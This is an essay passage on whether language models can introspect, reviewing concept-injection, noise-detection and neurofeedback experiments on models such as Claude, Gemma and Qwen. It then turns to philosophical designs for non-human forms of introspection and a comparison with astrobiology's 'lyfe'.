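Lederman and Mahowald also used control questions that were closer to the original than Lindsey's. They asked, for instance, whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. With injections at many layers, models answered yes to this as often as to the question about themselves. Some layers showed a clear difference, but a bias towards yes remained. With an injection at layer 30, Qwen answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often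 than either when asked whether it detected a thought injected into itself. The evidence for introspection is therefore the gap between the rates of yes answers to the question about the model itself and to the closest control question, which is smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found evidence against the simplest form of the bias, in which an injection pushes activations along a single "yes" direction. If that were how injections worked, pushing the opposite way should produce "no". They subtracted one concept's vector from another's, for example bread minus snow, and then reversed the result. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, both directions led it to report an injection 23 per cent of the time.

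### Detecting a concept without knowing which

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word. Sometimes the injected vector pushes the answer towards the right word instead.

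Two of their results support this. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections nearly as often, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. In the terms used for repertoires, these models group their states as normal or unusual but are much worse at characterising the unusual ones. A correct name is weak evidence of introspection because a model injected with a bread vector tends to talk about bread even without introspecting.

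Singh and colleagues ask whether the models detect anything about their own states. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models might therefore be responding to anything odd, including odd text.

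This is a good reason to doubt that models recognise an injection as such. But a mind can represent its own state without knowing where it came from. A woman with a tune in her head may not know whether she heard it on the radio that morning or thought of it herself. Odd text also doesn't always cause a false alarm. Lederman and Mahowald made their models appear to reply "Bread" instead of "Ok" when the researcher explained the experiment, and neither model then claimed to detect a thought unless there was a real injection. However, a stray word is much less odd than an instruction to be obsessed, and the two studies used different models.

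Researchers can avoid the problem of models guessing concepts by using meaningless noise instead. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight open models, including Qwen3.8-27B. They showed each model two sentences and disturbed its activations on one of them, either by adding random numbers or by setting some activations to zero. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model picked out the disturbed sentence at least about 80 per cent of the time, and most reached 100 per cent. The models could still say which sentence was about animals, so they were not simply choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

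When given a single undisturbed sentence to judge, each model reported a disturbance at most 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest noise levels tested, most models reported the disturbance at least 95.9 per cent of the time. They detected disturbances much more reliably than concepts, but it is harder to say what they represent when they do. Someone on a crackling phone line can notice that a sentence came through badly without knowing whether the fault is in the line or in her ears. The models may similarly register a badly processed sentence without representing the processing as their own.

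### How the detection works

Macar and colleagues traced the process in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. They injected concepts at layer 37 and followed the effects through features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular things:

1. The injected vector activates many features in the next few layers. Each responds to a disturbance in certain directions, and more strongly as the disturbance grows. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers.
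2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller set of later features, called gates, which normally promote the answer "No".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer that it detects a thought.

The gates make the model answer that it detects no injected thought, unless one of many signals suppresses them. When Macar and colleagues restored the gates to their normal level during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the suppressed gate levels into trials without an injection, the model reported detecting a thought up to 25 per cent of the time. Restoring the gates had much less effect on whether the model could name the concept when made to guess. Naming relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits the finding that models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

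The circuit is plausibly introspective, since it carries information about the model's activations to its report by a fairly short route. But many of the gates also respond to ordinary text that comes before negative answers, so they may belong to a general mechanism for saying no. Singh and colleagues would also object that a signal can track unusual activations without representing them as the model's own. Tracing the circuit shows how the report depends on the injection, but doesn't settle whether the signal represents the activations as the model's own.

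Training seems to build much of this circuit. Before assistant training, Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the ability to tell injection trials from others appeared with preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Training it only to imitate good answers did not produce this ability. Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo could locate noise better than chance before either kind of training, so detecting noise and detecting concepts are probably separate abilities.

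Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an open Qwen model and removed the injection before the model answered, so it had to rely on stored activations. According to Macar and colleagues, signs of detection appeared in the middle layers but were mostly absent from the answers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent.

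Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse harmful requests. Removing the activation pattern behind refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false-alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The model may only have become more likely to say yes, without becoming better at detecting injections. If its true false-alarm rate was 0.1 per cent before the change, its sensitivity, measured as d′, was just over 1.8 both before and after. Adding a specially trained vector worked better, raising detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. Macar and colleagues also cite Rivera and Africa, who trained a model to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and name 71.2 per cent of new concepts. Such training may give a model a new mechanism for this one task instead of revealing an ability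 it already had.

### Giving models feedback on their activations

In human neurofeedback, a person watches a display of her own brain activity and learns to change it. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the idea to language models. They showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations as it read. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, or produce activations that matched a given label. The feedback was only text in the prompt and did not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers found that models could do both tasks to some extent.

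The labels also reflected what the sentences said. If the sentences labelled 1 all describe kind acts, a model can predict the label by recognising kind acts, without access to its activations. To remove this link, Singh and colleagues calculated labels from an arbitrary pattern in the activations, and the models' accuracy fell to nearly what they would have scored by always giving the most common label. For another kind of label, a simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models.

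In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two conflicting beliefs was stronger, such as the learned belief that Paris is the capital of France or a claim in the prompt that Rome is. Injecting a state that encoded the second belief shifted the models' reports. But Singh and colleagues could predict the correct reports from names such as "Paris" and "Rome" alone, so the injection may have disturbed a calculation about the two cities rather than a report on the model's beliefs.

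A model that can choose its words can change its activations by writing something different. To rule this out, *In-Context Neurofeedback* made four open models repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations and tried to raise it. The activations drifted in much the same way whether the score rewarded one direction, rewarded the opposite one or was random. A few effects were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent.

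*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated a model's control of its activations from its choice of words. In the first experiment, a model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score based either on its own activations or on another model's. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100. But they moved other models' scores about as much, so they had probably learned from the feedback which sentences scored well.

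In the second experiment the sentence stayed the same, so the models could not change the score by choosing different words. Seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, the score was slightly higher when they were told to raise it than when they were told to lower it. By the last turn, the gap was 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. Baldelli and colleagues subtracted the effects of random scores, so the remaining gap is good evidence of some control. But it doesn't show that the models sense their activations, because they were given the score as feedback. A woman watching a heart monitor might learn to raise her pulse by remembering an argument, even if she could not feel her pulse.

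Models have more control when the instruction names a concept. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations matched the vector for aquariums more closely than when he asked them not to think about aquariums. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as asking directly. In older models the concept was still present in the last layer, just before the output, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded by then, so Opus 4.1 could apparently represent the concept without moving towards saying it. Lindsey points out that this kind of control may not require introspection.

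### Access that depends on layer, and rereading

Information in a language model moves from earlier layers to later ones, and these layers have no obvious equivalent in a person. At each new token, a layer can also use what the layers before it computed for previous tokens. But something that first appears in a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model outputs it as text and then reads it. A state could therefore affect what the model does but arise too late to reach the mechanisms that would put it into words.

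*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) tested whether a language model could report preferences it had learned. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random, hidden weights for features like noise and price. Midway through training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports of the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report the weights. By then, it was storing the preferences five or six layers earlier than before.

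To test whether location mattered, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model. The model reported its preferences markedly better than when they trained the later layers too. They also found that models that reported accurately used more of the same components for choosing and reporting than models that reported inaccurately. The model learned these preferences as those of characters such as Gregor Samsa, so its reports may draw on stored knowledge about the characters rather than on its own current state. But the result gives researchers a way to look for introspection without trusting the model's reports.

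The best layer for injecting a concept also depends on the task. Injection at the layer where Opus 4.1 most easily detected injected concepts had no effect on whether it accepted a false answer as its own. Injection slightly over halfway through the network had the strongest effect on this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of representations that Claude can report. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places these in a band of intermediate layers and compares them to the global neuronal workspace, a theory of which brain activity people can report.

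A model can also learn about its own states by rereading what it wrote. It normally has every word of its recent output as input, whereas a person usually has only a rough memory of what she said a minute ago. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting an injected thought, used the word "amphitheaters" in an odd place, and then corrected itself. Lindsey did not count such cases as successes because the model could have inferred the injection from its text. Kammerer and Frankish could count them as indirect introspection, much as they would for a person who learns what she believes by interpreting her inner speech.

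### Describing a language model

The table uses the same dimensions and columns as the one for rhesus monkeys.

| Dimension | Known | Disputed | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Some models detect injected concepts and noise | Whether they represent their own states or only register something odd | Whether they can detect an injected mood |
| Directness | In Gemma, a short chain of features links an injection to the report | Whether the gates are specific to self-report | Whether reports of ordinary states use the same route |
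| Format | Models can report an injection without naming the concept | Whether the signal is more than a measure of oddness | Whether a model can combine it with other beliefs to reach new conclusions |
| Flexibility | Prompts and training greatly change how often models report injections | Whether training improves detection or mainly makes models readier to report | Whether a model can choose which of its layers to examine |
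| Unity | Detecting and naming use largely separate mechanisms | Whether reportable states share a single workspace | Whether the mechanisms correct one another |
| Reliability | Released Claude models gave almost no false alarms but missed most injections | How much detection remains after allowing for a bias towards yes | Whether accuracy about injected states predicts accuracy about natural ones |
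| Use | Opus 4.1 uses earlier activations to judge whether it meant an answer | Whether control of activations involves representing them | Whether detecting a concept makes a model check work the concept may have affected |

The monkey table described one species, but this one combines results from Claude, Gemma, Qwen and other models. No single model has an entry for every row. Even for one model, an entry can change with the layer, the strength of the injection or the wording of the question. Anyone describing how a particular model introspects should record its version and these settings beside each result.

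## Constructing forms of introspection that no known mind has

Researchers can't test an alien's memory or change its activations, so to describe how it might introspect, they have to invent a design and work out what that design would do for a creature that had it.

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman invited scholars to describe "the space of possible minds". Murray Shanahan, one of the two researchers who asked Gemini about its temperature, took up the idea in *Conscious exotica*, an essay that RealClearBooks republished in 2020. The space contains crows and octopuses, but also minds from other planets and minds that could have evolved on Earth under different conditions. It includes these possible minds even if we are alone in the universe. On Edge.org, Shanahan asks how consciousness is distributed through this space, and whether a sufficiently intelligent being has to be conscious.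 He returns to these "exotica" in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) and in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), which asks whether any idea of consciousness could fit something as strange as a language model without a body. Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds* quotes him placing such minds at the edge of a "void of inscrutability".

Kammerer and Frankish explore a smaller space of forms of introspection, leaving consciousness aside. They propose two ways to find forms that no known mind has. A theorist can modify a model of a real introspective system, or start with a model of mental states and ask which patterns in them would be worth tracking.

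### Changing a real system

The theorist can try four kinds of change: adding or removing a device, altering how a device works, altering its repertoire, or altering how the devices coordinate.

Human introspection is a natural starting point, though researchers disagree about how it works. Wayne Wu, who contributed *On Possible and Actual Human Introspection* to the commentaries on Kammerer and Frankish, develops a model of actual human introspection in his book *Movements of the Mind*. *Wu, Movements of the Mind. Post 5*, a blog post about the book, describes a simple form. A woman looking at a red square can say "there is a red square" or "I see a red square". She attends to the square in the same way both times, then applies a different concept. Her introspection is therefore about as reliable as her eyesight, and she can only guess about things she isn't attending to.

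Wu thinks introspection is usually more complex than this and combines several sources. His example is whether things at the edge of your vision look blurry. Philosophers who have published on the question all say no, but in *Prècis of Movements of the Mind* he estimates that up to half of the people he asks at talks say yes. He suggests that we recognise blur by comparison. When an optician shows us a letter through one lens and then another, we remember the first view while looking at the second. Outside the optician's office, people may bring different assumptions to the question and so give different answers.

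An engineer could change this model by removing the memory. The creature might then have very blurred vision and still correctly report seeing a letter, but it could not learn about blur by comparing two glimpses. If the engineer instead added a sensor for how well the creature's eye was focused, it could detect blur without comparing anything. Both creatures are possible even if Wu is wrong about people.

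### A creature that monitors its limbs' plans

Kammerer and Frankish suggest octopuses as another starting point. If octopuses monitored themselves in a way that was simple but unlike ours, a theorist could elaborate it into something no octopus has. Imagine an animal with eight limbs, each of which can find food, choose a target and plan a reach by itself. The central brain can see where the limbs are but not what they are about to do. An engineer could change this in four steps:

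1. She adds a device that sends each limb's plan to the centre before the limb moves.
2. She makes its output more belief-like. A tingle would indicate only that something was about to happen, but a message with separate parts for limb, target and time lets the centre compare plans.
3. She gives it a repertoire that sorts plans by limb, and by whether the limb is still choosing or is ready to move.
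4. She lets the centre cancel a plan. If no reply arrives within a fifth of a second, the limb goes ahead.

The creature could now represent something like "limb 3 is going for the crab, and I would rather it didn't". This is similar to a smoker catching his hand reaching for the packet, except that the creature would know of the plan before the limb moved, whereas the smoker notices the movement itself. This assumes that the limbs and the centre share one mind. If they don't, the centre is only receiving messages from its neighbours, as Aleph may be in Schwitzgebel and Nelson's example.

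The device would stop the creature from getting in its own way. Suppose that on each hunt, every pair of limbs has an independent 2 per cent chance of forming plans that clash. Eight limbs make 28 pairs, so the chance of at least one clash is:

1 − 0.98²⁸ = 43 per cent

Suppose also that the creature loses 10 points in a hunt with a clash. If it waits for the centre, there are no clashes, but it loses 2 points per hunt because some prey escapes.

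| Limbs | Pairs | Chance of a clash | Average gain from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2% | −1.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 18% | −0.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 26% | 0.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 43% | 2.3 |

With these figures, the device is worth having only for a creature with at least six limbs. It also makes a new kind of mistake possible. If a limb drops its plan just after reporting it, the creature will represent itself as intending something that no part of it still intends.

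A simpler alternative is for neighbouring limbs to inhibit each other directly. This would prevent many clashes without any introspection, because the information would never reach the mind as a whole. The central device is better when the reason for stopping a limb depends on information that only the centre has, such as that a predator is watching from above.

An experimenter could use this to look for the device. She could show the creature a predator just after two limbs have chosen to leave cover, but before they move. If those two stop and the others go on feeding under the rock, the centre may know which limbs planned what. But it may instead have sent all the limbs a general order to stay under cover, leaving each to check its own plan.

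A better test would train the creature to indicate which limb will move next by pressing a lever. The experimenter would then change one limb's plan before that limb moved, without changing anything the central brain could see. If the creature's answer changed before any muscle tensed, the central brain must be getting its information from the limb.

### An agent that stamps its beliefs

Kammerer and Frankish's other route is to look for patterns in mental states that would help a system control itself, whereas cognitive scientists look for patterns that explain what the system does. Patterns useful for self-control should be easy to detect, easy to change and highly predictive, and few groups of beliefs meet all three conditions.

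| Group of beliefs | Easy to detect? | Easy to change? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that are false | No, or the agent would not hold them | Yes | Yes |
| Those formed while facing north | Yes, with a compass | Yes | No |
| Early ones that support many others | Yes, with a record of what rests on what | No, because so much depends on them | Yes |
| Those from a single informant | Yes, with a record of the source | Yes, the agent can recheck them | Yes, because a liar's claims tend to fail together |

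People cannot pick out the last group by introspection, but an agent could if it labelled each belief with its source and date. The label records the belief's history, but the agent holds the belief now, so reading the label can still be introspection.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 beliefs, 50 of which came from an informant who turns out to be a liar. Twenty of her claims are false, as are 19 of the agent's other 950 beliefs. With stamps that show which beliefs came from her, the agent can recheck those 50 and find 20 errors. Without stamps, it would have to check about 500 beliefs at random to find as many.

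Stamps also prevent the agent from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it has no idea whether a bridge is open until two people say it is. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the odds that the bridge is open are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94 per cent. If both are repeating one person who is right 80 per cent of the time, the probability is only 80 per cent. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs stamps that record the original source as well as the last speaker.

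The date is useful for beliefs about things that change. If a ferry has a 5 per cent chance of moving to another pier each month, the chance that it has stayed at the same pier for a year is only 54 per cent (0.95¹²). The agent should check a year-old belief about the pier before setting off.

The stamps get longer when the agent starts to reason. A conclusion drawn from three beliefs may need three sources on its stamp, a conclusion drawn from three of those may need nine, and one at the next step may need 27. Recording only the latest step would save space, but the agent could then miss a lie further back. The agent could also doubt too much. Throwing out everything the informant had said would remove 30 true beliefs along with the 20 false ones. An enemy who could forge stamps could also choose what the agent distrusted.

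To find out whether an agent works like this, an experimenter could have someone tell it facts about unrelated subjects for a week, then reveal that she began lying on Wednesday. The agent should keep what she said before Wednesday and stop relying on what she said from then on, unless it also learned it elsewhere. An agent with a full log of its conversations could do the same by searching the log. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could change the source on one stamp while leaving the belief and the log alone. This would change which beliefs the agent doubted only if it used its stamps.

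### Is this just invention?

Anyone with enough imagination could keep inventing creatures like these. Stoljar's complaint that the definition is too general makes this more worrying, because a loose definition will admit nearly all of them. Kammerer and Frankish respond by concentrating on forms of introspection that would help a system control its behaviour efficiently. Their phenomenalist, neuralist and controller don't yet pass this test, because Kammerer and Frankish specify only how these creatures would describe themselves. For the limbed creature, we can also work out when monitoring would be wasteful. If pairs of limbs clashed a tenth as often, it would not be worthwhile even with eight limbs.

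Kammerer and Frankish also suggest simulating designs in software, building them into robots, or making prostheses that would extend people's introspection. An engineer could compare two eight-armed robots that differed only in whether the centre received the limbs' plans. The comparison would need to meet Fleming's requirement that measures separate introspection from response bias and first-order processes, because a robot might have fewer clashes if its limbs planned better or if its centre cancelled nearly everything.

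A robot that passed would prove that the design works, but not that any alien has it, because that depends on the alien's body and surroundings, and the figures for clashes and lost prey are made up. The designs are best treated as conditional predictions about what would be useful to a certain kind of creature.

### The comparison with "lyfe"

Astrobiologists have a similar problem, in that they know of life on only one planet. Bartlett and Wong (2020), in *Defining Lyfe in the Universe*, argue that most standard definitions are too narrow. They compare searching with NASA's definition, which requires a chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, to playing darts by aiming only at the bullseye. They keep the word "life" for the kind on Earth, and define "lyfe" as anything that does four things:

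- It uses up energy from its surroundings to maintain its own order (dissipation).
- Its size or numbers can grow exponentially in ideal conditions (autocatalysis).
- It keeps its internal conditions within limits (homeostasis).
- It records and processes information, and acts on it in ways that help it survive or spread (learning).

None of these four processes is defined in terms of cells or DNA. Similarly, Kammerer and Frankish define introspection without mentioning brains or inner speech. Bartlett and Wong call a system that performs only some of the four processes "sublyfe". A comparable near miss for introspection is a "spylike" monitor, which represents a system's states but controls nothing. Bartlett and Wong derived their processes from the familiar case of life on Earth, and Kammerer and Frankish likewise took their five features of a repertoire from humans.

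But biologists know a lot about how organisms on Earth carry out the four processes, whereas philosophers still disagree about whether people have an inner monitor. That uncertainty makes human introspection harder to generalise from than life on Earth.

The comparison also fails because introspection depends on where a system's boundaries are. Bartlett and Wong apply their definition to whole systems, and think an ecosystem or a planet may be the best scale. A virus alone does none of the four things, but viruses together with bacteria and nutrients can multiply, so Bartlett and Wong don't need to settle whether a virus is alive. But introspection is about a system's *own* states, so we need to know where the limbed creature's mind ends before we can say whether its centre introspects.

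### Would alien introspection resemble ours?

Aliens would face some of the problems that introspection helps to solve, such as deciding when to look again before acting and, if they live in groups, what to tell others and what to hide. Wu's simple form of introspection might be fairly easy to evolve. An alien that could already attend to things and report them, even one that navigated by echo, would need only a new concept to apply at the end of that process.

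But the same problem can have several solutions. Humans and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, and only the human version has a blind spot. Insects have compound eyes instead. Kammerer and Frankish point out that evolution and culture don't always find the best solution, so we may fail to track useful patterns in our own mental states. Aliens might also have different mental states from ours. A solitary species, for instance, might not feel embarrassment.

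When different minds face the same problems, we therefore have more reason to expect them to use introspection for similar purposes than to expect them to share mechanisms or categories. An alien that can gather information before it chooses may well have some signal of its own uncertainty, but there is much less reason to think that it would sort its states into beliefs, desires and moods.

Animals on Earth provide only limited evidence about this. Rhesus monkeys resemble us in some ways, but they may have inherited the relevant abilities from an ancestor we share. Kammerer and Frankish think that finding introspection in crows or octopuses would be more informative, because it would be less likely to come from a common ancestor. So far, results from birds are mixed, and there are hardly any from octopuses.

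Artificial agents that communicate mainly with one another could be another case, especially if they develop their own ways of monitoring themselves as they improve, as Kammerer and Frankish suggest. Suppose a group of agents pass jobs around, and their signals change only according to whether the jobs get done. They might settle on one signal for any state in which a half-finished job tends to go wrong if another agent takes over. Some of these states would look to us like doubt, and others like being in the middle of something, but no English word would cover them all.

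If many such groups instead developed concepts like belief and desire, this would be evidence that useful alternatives are rare. The agents would have to develop these self-descriptions without learning from human text. Present language models do learn from it, so, as with the monkeys, any resemblance to us may be inherited.
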